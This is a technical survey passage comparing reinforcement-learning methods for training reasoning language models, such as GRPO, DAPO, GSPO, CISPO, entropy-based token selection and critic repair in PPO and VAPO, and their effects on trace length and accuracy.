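Length normalization probably explains only a small part of the growth in R1-Zero's responses. Some of the best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues themselves, who ran R1-Zero and its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on the same 500 mathematics questions. The average correct answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206, both about an eightfold increase. If length normalization had driven the growth, wrong answers should have grown by a larger factor than correct ones, and correct answers should not have grown longer because of it at all.

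The comparison is imperfect. R1-Zero fails on fewer and harder questions than the base model, which should inflate the length of its wrong answers. But the averages exclude answers that reached the length limit, which could hide some of the growth.

If the division did not make correct answers longer, the reward probably did, because longer traces succeeded more often. That does not establish whether new kinds of reasoning made them succeed. Liu and colleagues found that before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" and sometimes went back to verify a problem. They counted such passages by searching for a short list of phrases, such as "double-check", and having a second model confirm the matches. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model. But on nearly half the questions, its answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without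 it, based on 100 sampled answers per question. That comparison may underestimate the benefit of reflection, since a model might check its work mostly when an attempt is going badly.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained ten other base models with different starting points, using the same recipe for each, and had GPT-4o label the behaviours in their traces. Traces grew longer in nine of the ten.

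- In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of answers to about 50%.
- DeepSeek-Math-7B went from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200, with three to four times as much verification and enumeration of cases as before. Its average accuracy rose from 11% to 29%.
- Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed these behaviours from the beginning and changed little, though their accuracy improved by 15 or 16 points.
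- Mistral-7B-v0.1 often ran into the length limit with incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

Length alone would not distinguish the first of these models from the last. Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B, but they report virtually no checking or reflection early in training, whereas Zeng and colleagues found plenty. The two teams used different prompts and questions. Yu and colleagues' model did come to question its own steps as training went on, though they show this with examples instead of counts. They trained it with the all-token average, so this change does not need GRPO's division.

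The task can also make traces shorter. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about sound recordings. Under plain GRPO, its responses shrank almost to nothing because it learned to answer without writing any reasoning first. Rewarding the answer encourages a trace only if the trace helps the model answer.

### Runs that change only the averaging

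A cleaner test keeps the advantages the same and changes only the divisor, as Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) did with several small models in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, averaging per trace made training unstable, and wrong answers became much longer than correct ones. The same happened with another method that divides by length. Per-trace averaging caused no instability in a model that had already learned to write long traces by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

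Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much length varies among answers to the same question. At the start of training, the standard deviation of length within a question was 110% of the mean for the base model and 45% for the other. Weights of $1/T_i$ are harmless when traces are about equally long, but a token in a 200-token answer counts forty times as much as one in an 8,000-token answer.

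There is also less direct evidence for this. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train some models only on wrong traces and others only on correct ones. When they cut off all answers at 8,192 tokens, scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination fell by 5.3 points (at 1.5 billion parameters) and 3.9 points (at 7 billion) for the models trained on wrong traces, and by 3.8 and 1.3 points for those trained on correct traces. Penalizing wrong traces therefore seems to have left traces longer than rewarding correct ones did. But training also had a limit of 8,192 tokens, so every correct trace was also an example of finishing within that limit.

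Equal weights do not keep traces short either. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the all-token average and no length penalty, its answers to the 2024 examination exceeded 12,000 tokens and 19.5% were correct. A version trained with a length penalty got 24.7% correct with about 6,600 tokens. Removing the division makes the objective neutral to length, so it doesn't penalize a detour like B's.

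The effect on accuracy is smaller than one might expect from the theoretical dispute. Yu and colleagues expected the all-token average to help the model learn more from good long traces and to punish the gibberish and repetition they saw in bad ones. When they added it to their recipe, accuracy on the 2024 examination rose from 41% to 42%. A one-point gain on 30 questions could easily be luck. They value the change mainly because training became more stable and length grew in what they call a healthier way, though their recipe already included a penalty for overlong answers by then.

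In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the averages in four settings, keeping everything else identical. They also identified a drawback of the all-token average. If B had skipped its detour and taken 200 tokens, the two correct traces would have 300 tokens in total and the two wrong ones 500, so penalties would make up 62.5% of the total push. Their method, Balanced Aggregation, averages over tokens separately within the correct and the wrong traces, then weights each set by its number of traces. In this case it would restore an even split between rewards and penalties without favouring A over B.

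The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, at the end of training on six benchmarks of mathematics and coding.

| Model and training questions | Per trace | All tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

The two standard averages reached peak accuracies less than 1.5 points apart, but accuracy tended to fall further after the peak with the all-token average. Huang and colleagues conclude that the all-token average suits models whose traces vary a lot in length, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while averaging per trace suits models whose wrong answers are much longer than their correct ones, such as Qwen3-1.7B. This explanation is plausible, but the final scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17k are evidence against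 it.

Long wrong traces contain more decisions, and the policy gradient counts each decision once, so the uneven split is not a bias in the way GRPO's division is. In a finite batch, however, an update made up mostly of penalties may be less stable, which could explain the late losses.

### When the same division shortens traces

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the length bias has little effect in GRPO because the pushes from correct and wrong traces roughly balance. This agrees with the example above, in which a choice of length at the outset got no net push. But the argument leaves out the bias's opposite effects on traces already succeeding and traces already failing, and the paper includes no run of GRPO without the division.

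Their main target is GSPO, which uses one importance ratio per trace. The ratio has an exponent of $1/T_i$, so the gradient divides the sum over tokens by the trace's length, even though the loss formula doesn't show this division directly. Tokens in A and B therefore get the same unequal weights as under GRPO. GSPO also discards whole traces whose ratio has moved too far from 1, and with the usual settings it discards more wrong traces than correct ones. The remaining update mostly reinforces correct traces, and dividing that reinforcement by length favours short ones. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, its responses grew longer under GRPO but collapsed in length under GSPO.

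Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO) multiplies each trace's loss by its length to cancel the hidden division in GSPO. On validation questions, a 7-billion-parameter text model wrote an average of 3,940 tokens when trained with LUSPO and 2,611 when trained with GSPO. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 11,014 tokens with LUSPO and 6,757 with GSPO, and its accuracy on the 2024 examination was 83.6% with LUSPO and 76.7% with GSPO.

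Removing the division made traces longer here but limited their growth in the experiment with Dr. GRPO. The results can differ because the division weakens both rewards and penalties in a long trace, so its effect on length depends on which of the two dominates the update. Length also depends on the training questions. Under GSPO, the vision-language model's responses collapsed in length on one set of questions but grew when Liu, Yin and colleagues mixed in harder mathematics.

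### PPO and problems the model never solves

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, offer another account of growing traces, based on PPO. PPO trains a second network to estimate the prefix value $V$ at each token. The advantage of a token is a weighted sum of the later changes in this estimate, ending with the surprise at the final reward:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

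Here $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, $r_t$ is zero except at the last token, and $\lambda$ is often 0.95. Suppose a wrong answer gets a reward of −0.5 and the network's estimates stay near zero. The last token gets an advantage of −0.5, a token 14 places earlier gets about half of that, and a token 100 places earlier gets only −0.003. These penalties add up to about −10 however long the trace is. PPO implementations usually divide this total by the trace's length, so the average penalty per token is 0.1 for a trace as long as C and 0.025 for one as long as D.

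The formula favours length even without the division. At token 100, C stops and gets −0.5 for stopping. D continues past token 100 and gets almost no penalty there, because its own failure is 300 tokens ahead. Training therefore pushes the model to continue rather than end its answer. GRPO does not have this asymmetry because it assigns a single advantage to the whole trace. The effect in PPO should fade once the value network learns to predict failure, because the −0.5 reward then matches its prediction. Fatemi and colleagues' theorem assumes that some prediction error remains.

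In one experiment, researchers used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer earned −0.5. As its responses grew longer, the loss fell. They take this correlation as direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives the growth. But the correlation is weak evidence, because dividing a roughly fixed total by more tokens lowers the average loss, whatever made the responses longer. The growth itself is better evidence, since the model had no correct answers to learn from.

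On unsolvable problems, by contrast, GRPO shortened responses to fewer than 80 tokens. Every advantage was zero, so the only remaining training signal was the penalty for departing from the original model. Responses probably shrank because a shorter text accumulates less of this penalty.

Fatemi and colleagues also dispute Liu and colleagues' explanation for GRPO. They object that a longer trace has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor. This is true of the total, which is 0.25 for both C and D, but the model's choices depend on the weight of each token. They argue instead that the update for a wrong trace makes its final, end-of-text token less likely, which encourages longer answers. But other wrong traces continue at the same point, and the update makes their next tokens less likely too. If all tokens have equal weight, the two effects cancel on average, so their explanation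 works only if the update divides by length.

Their results on solvable problems are more useful. They trained on three sets of four contest problems, which the model initially solved between 16% and 38% of the time. With both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose and responses became shorter. They then trained two reasoning models with PPO on only eight mathematics problems, with no reward for brevity. Average response length across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens in the smaller model and from 5,249 to 3,149 in the larger one. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of a large gain on multiple-choice science questions. Both models lost between one and about three points on all three mathematics benchmarks. Much of the text in the original traces was evidently unnecessary, though some of what training removed may have helped with the mathematics.

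### The averages developers use

Most recent open recipes no longer average the loss per trace. *Magistral* (Mistral, 2025) divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group. *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025) divides it by the number of tokens in the batch and also drops the division by the standard deviation. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, adopts DAPO's loss, and Huang and colleagues describe the all-token average as the default in verl, one of the libraries that Liu and colleagues criticized. The formula in the Kimi k1.5 report (Moonshot AI, 2025) uses the log-probability of the whole response without dividing by its length.

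DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team are exceptions. The formula for DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) still divides by the length of each trace, although it no longer divides by the standard deviation. Qwen's GSPO keeps the division by length inside its importance ratio. Published formulas do not always match what developers ran, as the five PPO implementations showed.

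## Token-level and sequence-level clipping

GSPO's hidden division by length is in its importance ratio, which corrects for changes in the policy since it generated the traces. *DAPO* splits each batch into 16 parts and updates the policy on each in turn, so the policy has changed 15 times by the time training reaches the last part.

### Correcting for an older policy

Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the traces and $\pi$ the current one. For any quantity $f$ that depends on the trace,

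$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, f(y)\right]$$

If the old policy writes trace B 10% of the time and the current policy would write it 15% of the time, B appears in the old policy's samples two thirds as often as it would in the current policy's. Counting each sample of B 1.5 times corrects for this.

The exact ratio for a trace is the product of its token ratios, which varies too much to be useful for long traces. If the token ratios vary independently by about 5%, the product is typically off by a factor of 2.7 for 400 tokens and about 2,000 for 23,000 tokens. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the separate token ratios of PPO and GRPO are a first-order approximation. It is accurate for a small step away from the old policy, but its error grows as the ratios of the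 other tokens move away from 1. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a compromise that multiplies only the ratios of tokens up to the current one.

Ratios can differ from 1 even before the first update. Most systems sample with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. Qi and colleagues found that this mismatch makes the ratio fluctuate most for improbable tokens.

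### How PPO clips

Since the correction is only good near the old policy, PPO stops reinforcing a token once its ratio $w_t$ has moved far enough in the direction that the advantage $A$ favours:

$$\min\big(w_t A,\; \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the two limits with the nearer limit, and $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond the limits, and that taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped objectives gives a lower bound on the unclipped objective.

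| Advantage | Ratio | Effect of the token on the update |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1.2 | None |
| Positive | Below 1.2 | Raises the token's probability |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | None |
| Negative | Above 0.8 | Lowers the token's probability |

Clipping removes a token from the update rather than shrinking its contribution, because the objective is flat beyond the limit and its gradient there is zero. The limits are also one-sided. If a token in a wrong trace has become three times as probable as it was, PPO does not clip it and multiplies its penalty by 3.

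Clipping can therefore treat tokens in a trace differently even when they all have the same advantage. However, it selects tokens by how far their probability has moved, regardless of what they contributed to the answer.

### One ratio for the whole trace

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replace the token ratios with their geometric mean:

$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t\right)^{1/T}$$

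For example, a correct trace of four tokens might have an advantage of +1 and token ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 1.5. The geometric mean of the ratios is $1.5^{1/4}$, or about 1.11. The table shows the weight each token would get, ignoring the averaging over tokens.

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratios, upper limit 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trace ratio, upper limit 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
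| Trace ratio, upper limit 1.0004 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one ratio per trace, clipping keeps or drops all of a trace's tokens together. The last row uses the upper limit from Zheng and colleagues' experiments, where the lower limit was 0.9997. Limits this narrow make sense only because real traces are long. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, a single token with a ratio of 1.5 raises the mean to about 1.0004 if nothing else has changed. In a 10,000-token trace, it would barely change the mean.

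Besides the mismatch between a correction per token and a reward per trace, Zheng and colleagues object that GRPO bases each token's weight on a single sample from the next-token distribution. They argue that the weight therefore adds noise instead of correcting anything, and that this noise builds up over long traces. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a weight based on one sample can be noisy but still right on average, and GSPO also has only one sample of each trace. GSPO's ratio isn't an exact correction either, as *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* points out. For the four-token trace, the exact ratio is 1.5.

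The case for GSPO rests more on its results. Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with GRPO and with GSPO, taking four update steps per batch. In this mixture-of-experts model, only a few of the many sub-networks, called experts, process each token. After a single update, about 10% of the experts the model activated for the same text had changed, which made the token ratios swing widely. GRPO trained properly only when the team stored the original choice of experts and reused it in the update. GSPO trained stably without this and reached higher training accuracy and benchmark scores with the same amount of computation.

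GSPO also excluded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients must be very noisy, since GSPO learned faster despite discarding far more data. Another possibility is that dropping the traces that have drifted furthest helps. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) supports this with a test on a model of the same family and size. The learning curves with and without GSPO's weights mostly overlapped when its clipping was kept. This is expected, because the geometric mean over a long trace is so close to 1 that multiplying by it changes little.

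These results all concern rewards, benchmark scores and stability. They don't show whether GSPO changes a model's chain of thought, apart from the effect on length seen in the LUSPO experiments.

### Why rare words reach the limit first

A limit on the ratio allows only a very small increase in an improbable token's probability. *DAPO* compares tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. With an upper limit of 1.2, the first can rise only to 0.012 before clipping removes it from the update. The second never reaches the limit, since its probability cannot exceed 1. Rare tokens also reach the limit sooner, because an update raises a chosen token's score in proportion to one minus its probability. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives a similar pattern and shows that a single range for all tokens biases the update.

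This matters for reasoning because the words that open a new line of thought are often improbable. The Chinese company MiniMax ran into the problem when it applied GRPO to a base model and long reasoning failed to develop. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), its training report, says that words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" were rare in the base model's output, and that their ratios rose sharply during updates. Clipping removed them after the first of 16 updates on each batch, so the other 15 could not reinforce them. If trace D had contained a "Wait" at token 201 that led back to the right rule, it would have been the most valuable word in the trace and among the most likely to be clipped.

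MiniMax traced the poor results to clipping through controlled experiments, but it gives no counts of these words. Qi and colleagues list the 50 tokens that GRPO clipped most often at step 50 of training Qwen3-4B-Base. In correct traces, the list includes "Wait", "Instead", "Next" and "Since", but also "the", digits and mathematical symbols. These are raw counts, so common tokens appear partly because they are common. The list confirms that clipping affects words like "Wait", but it doesn't show that they are clipped at a higher rate than other tokens.

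"Wait", "However" and "Thus" are also on the list for wrong traces, where clipping stops training from suppressing them further. Whether clipping makes a model reflect less overall depends on how often these words occur in correct and wrong traces, which neither team reports.

*ADaPT* (2026) describes a simpler case in which the first token decides whether the model reasons or answers directly. The method samples this token from a fixed distribution, so the ratio there was often far from 1. Clipping was frequent at this token but rare elsewhere, and the model learned little about when to reason.

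### Raising the limit

*DAPO* raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. The aim is to prevent entropy collapse. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the team's first runs, entropy fell quickly and some groups consisted of nearly identical traces. The traces in such a group usually receive identical rewards, so the group provides no training signal for GRPO.

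The effect of raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.28 compounds over batches. If each batch raised a token's probability by the maximum allowed, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would take 22 batches with a limit of 1.2 and 16 with a limit of 1.28. With the higher limit, entropy stayed higher and samples were more diverse. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 36% to 38%, but this is weak evidence because there were only 30 questions. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that the higher limit reduces entropy collapse.

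The best value for DAPO's upper clipping limit is hard to find. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) fitted curves to long training runs to estimate the pass rate at which each method would level off. Raising the limit increased this pass rate up to a point and then reduced it, whereas most settings in the study affected only how fast a run approached it.

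*DAPO* keeps the lower limit because removing it could push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. Qi and colleagues tested both limits on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by removing them for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but did little for learning speed. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but then entropy collapsed and the reward fell. Removing both worked best. So the lower limit, which applies to penalties, seems to matter at least as much as the upper limit, which applies to rewards, although most discussion of tokens such as "wait" and "however" concerns the upper limit.

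### Capping the weight and keeping the token

MiniMax found DAPO's higher limit less effective with 16 updates per batch. Its own remedy is CISPO, short for Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization, which limits the weight instead of dropping the token:

$$\text{sg}\big[\min(w_t,\, c)\big]\; A \,\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $c$ is the cap, and sg means the gradient treats the bracket as a constant. If $c$ were 1.2, the four-token trace would get weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1.2. In practice the cap can be much higher, and the last token would then keep its full weight of 1.5. In MiniMax's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on the 2024 examination in half as many steps.

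Khatri and colleagues ran the largest independent test. In early runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, CISPO and GSPO both had a much higher performance ceiling than DAPO's objective, with CISPO slightly ahead. Setting CISPO's upper clipping parameter to 4, 5 or 8 made no significant difference. But when they replaced CISPO with DAPO's objective in their finished recipe and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling was the same within the margin of error. The finished recipe also computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, which on its own had raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Part of CISPO's early lead may therefore have come from being less affected by problems that the other fixes later removed.

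Qi and colleagues had worse results with CISPO. It collapsed in a small test on problems the model could already solve, and again in one of their runs with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The small test used low numerical precision to expose instability, which may explain some of the disagreement with Khatri and colleagues.

They also identified which updates caused the collapse. Starting from an unstable method with no clipping, they blocked only the updates in wrong traces that had lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5. This stabilized training, although such updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. A limit on the ratio is poorly suited to catching these cases. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which is within the usual limits, while a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100 but barely changes the probability. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization,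 limits the change in probability itself. It learned faster and more stably than GRPO and CISPO in their main experiments.

### Training on the most uncertain fifth of tokens

If a few words decide the course of a trace, training might need only those words. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy at more than a million positions in traces by Qwen3-8B. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half of the positions, so the next token there was practically certain, and it was above 0.672 at only 20%. Words with high average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", while word endings and fragments of code or formulas had low entropy. The team calls the uncertain positions forking tokens because the trace could go several ways from there.

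They then trained three base models with DAPO's recipe, once on all tokens and once on only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives accuracy in per cent and average length in tokens, with the all-token result first.

| Model | 2024 examination | 2025 examination | Six benchmarks | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
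| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

It makes sense that most tokens are dispensable, because a token with a probability of 0.99 barely contributes to the gradient, and when the next token is almost certain, the choice can't change the expected reward much on average. Training on only the other 80% of tokens made the 8-billion-parameter model much worse. More surprisingly, leaving them out improved the larger models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since entropy stayed highest when they trained on about 20% of tokens. But the traces also became longer, by 60% for the 14-billion-parameter model, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning per question.

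There is little evidence from models outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training questions, so Wang and colleagues first had to train it on answers from Qwen3-32B. The restricted version then did better than the full one, but both scored so low that the team considers the result less convincing.

A later retest had mixed results. *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 400 steps with several versions of the rule. The versions' average accuracies near the end of training, in per cent, were as follows.

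| Run | MATH500 | 2024 examination | 2025 examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, all tokens | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| Top 20%, Wang and colleagues' script | 82.7 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Top 20% of the batch, DAPO's settings | 74.1 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Top 20% of each trace, DAPO's settings | 82.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 |

Each row is a single run. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the DAPO run with the training questions in different orders, its score on the 2024 examination had a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between the first two rows could therefore be luck, but the gap of about 13 points between the last two is less likely to be. They attribute the gap to the cutoff across the batch, which lets long, uncertain and mostly wrong traces keep most of their tokens, while short, confident and correct ones can lose nearly all of theirs. Wang and colleagues' formula allows a cutoff within smaller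 portions of the batch, which might be why their script did better.

The retest also suggests that traces grow because the model no longer learns from correct traces how to finish. The low-entropy tokens that the cutoff excludes include those that wrap up the reasoning and state the answer. With the cutoff applied to each trace, 26% of the final model's attempts at the 2024 examination reached the limit of 20,480 tokens without an answer, compared with 5% for DAPO. CreditFilter, Zhao and colleagues' own method, replaces the cutoff with weights that fall gradually as entropy falls, and gives every token of a correct trace at least a small weight. With this method, 4% of attempts ended without an answer, and accuracy was 33.8%.

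Entropy is also an imperfect sign of a real fork. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) found high entropy where the model was only choosing between "company" and "company's". *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compared the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy to the 1% with the lowest probability. The high-entropy tokens were mostly line breaks and terms such as "sqrt", while the low-probability tokens included "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps". Wang and colleagues ranked words by average entropy, which can give a different list. Several later methods, including those in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) and *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), keep all the tokens but treat them differently according to entropy.

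### What training reports use

Developers have not settled on one clipping rule. Khatri and colleagues describe DAPO's unequal limits as a widespread default. Alibaba used GSPO for later Qwen3 models, and a paper on agents for scientific peer review, *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), adopts it for stability in mixture-of-experts models. MiniMax still uses CISPO in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), with a cap on large weights and a lower bound of zero. Others combine the two levels. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) clips token and trace ratios separately, then mixes them, while *HISPO* (2026) works with segments of a trace.

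These reports mostly cite stability and efficiency as reasons for their clipping rules. MiniMax originally diagnosed a problem with the words in the trace, but its published test of the remedy measured accuracy. A more direct test would be to train the same model under each clipping rule and count how often it reconsiders a step and how often this corrects a mistake.

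## Estimating the value of each part of a trace

The clipping and entropy rules select tokens by their probability but still give every token they keep the advantage computed for its whole trace. Other methods estimate how the chance of a correct answer changes as the model writes and use those changes as advantages.

### Credit as a change in prefix value

When the only reward comes at the end, the credit for a segment is the change it makes in the prefix value $V$, the expected reward from that point on:

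$$A_k = V(h_{k+1}) - V(h_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is the question plus everything the model wrote before segment $k$.

Suppose the model answers the divisors question correctly half the time. D's correct factorization and check raise its chance of success to 0.8. Once it starts to multiply the exponents without adding 1 to each, it would rarely notice the mistake, so its chance falls to 0.1. The wrong answer brings the chance to 0.

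| Tokens of D | What the model does | Value before | Value after | Credit | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | Factorizes correctly and checks | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| 201–210 | Starts to multiply the wrong numbers | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 211–400 | Finishes and answers 6 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The intermediate values cancel, so the three credits sum to −0.5, which is D's reward minus the value of the question. Uniform credit gives every token −0.5. With prefix-value credit, training reinforces the factorization and the check even though D failed, and penalizes each token of the mistake seven times as strongly as each token after it. B's detour gets zero credit because adding up the divisors didn't change the model's chance of success.

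On average, this produces the same update as uniform credit, but exact prefix values would make the update less noisy. Uniform credit adds a lot of noise. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimated the credit of individual steps on a sample of competition problems and found that most steps hardly changed the chance of success. But prefix values have to be estimated, and inaccurate estimates can add noise of their own or push training in the wrong direction.

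### The learned critic in PPO

PPO combines the predictions of its second network, called the critic or value network, with the actual reward by generalized advantage estimation, a technique from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). The formula given earlier for PPO, a weighted sum of later changes in the prediction, can be rearranged as

$$A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{n-1}\,V(s_{t+n}) \;+\; \lambda^{T-t} R \;-\; V(s_t)$$

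The first two terms are a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and the final reward $R$. With $\lambda = 0$, only the next prediction counts, and the advantage is the change in prefix value across a single token. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is $R - V(s_t)$. Raising $\lambda$ makes the estimate depend less on the critic, which may be wrong, and more on a single outcome, which may be due to luck.

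At the common setting of 0.95, the reward has a weight of about one billionth in the advantage of the first token of D. The advantages early in a long trace therefore come almost entirely from comparing the critic's value estimates with its own later estimates.

Even a perfect critic leaves some noise at this setting. If the drop of 0.7 in D happened at token 201 alone, token 200 would still be assigned −0.67 and token 187 about −0.34, although both are part of the check, which is sound. This noise cancels over many traces, because other continuations from the same point go well.

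### Repairing the critic

In practice, critics for long traces have been far from perfect. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on contest mathematics with ordinary PPO. The model's traces soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell, which the team attributed to two faults in the critic.

The critic's first error comes from how developers initialize it. They often start from a reward model, which is trained to score only finished texts and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The predicted value then rises as the trace gets longer, whatever the trace contains. Almost every token therefore seems better than expected, especially the early ones, and the policy learned to write less. The effect on length depends on the direction of the critic's error. Fatemi and colleagues' account of PPO, which assumed a critic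 whose predictions stayed near zero, found that wrong answers got longer instead.

The second fault is that PPO also uses $\lambda = 0.95$ to calculate the critic's training targets, so the real outcome contributes almost nothing to the targets for early tokens.

The team's method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), addresses each problem. It first trains the critic on the final rewards of sampled traces while the policy is frozen. When policy training begins, it keeps $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets but uses $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy's advantages. With traces limited to about 8,000 tokens, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination was 5.6% with PPO, 35.8% with GRPO and 41.9% with VC-PPO. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%, but the two were about equal on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming.

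When Yuan and colleagues also set $\lambda$ to 1 for the policy, accuracy fell to 29.4%, below GRPO. Each token's advantage was then the final reward minus its own prefix value, so a separate baseline for every prefix wasn't enough to beat a group average. VC-PPO's gain depended on using the critic's later predictions in place of the single outcome. The advantage formula adds these predictions, and errors in them bias the update. Yuan and colleagues' argument that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient therefore applies only to the value the formula subtracts.

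*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, builds on VC-PPO and makes $\lambda$ depend on the length $T$ of the trace:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,T}$$

This gives $\lambda = 0.8$ for A, 0.95 for D and 0.998 for a trace of 10,000 tokens. The estimate extends roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens ahead, or about 5% of the trace, which is 20 tokens in D and 500 in the 10,000-token trace. The final reward still has almost no direct weight at the start of a trace, so information about it has to reach the early tokens through the critic's value predictions.

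Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, VAPO reached 60% on the 2024 examination. The table shows what happened when the team removed one component at a time.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| VAPO | 60 |
| Without training the critic first | 11 |
| Without separate $\lambda$ for critic and policy | 33 |
| Without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| Without the higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without the all-token average | 53 |
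| Without imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Without several samples per question | 55 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

The largest losses came from undoing repairs to the critic, which shows how much a bad critic hurts but not how much a good one helps. The comparison with DAPO is more relevant to that benefit, because DAPO gives each trace a single advantage and shares VAPO's clipping limit, averaging and group sampling. However, unlike DAPO, VAPO also trains directly on its own correct answers, as in supervised learning. Without this extra training, its lead shrinks from ten points to four, so at most part of the lead comes from finer credit. The ten-point lead is unlikely to be chance, because three repeated VAPO runs all peaked at 60 or 61. VAPO's traces also grew longer than DAPO's.

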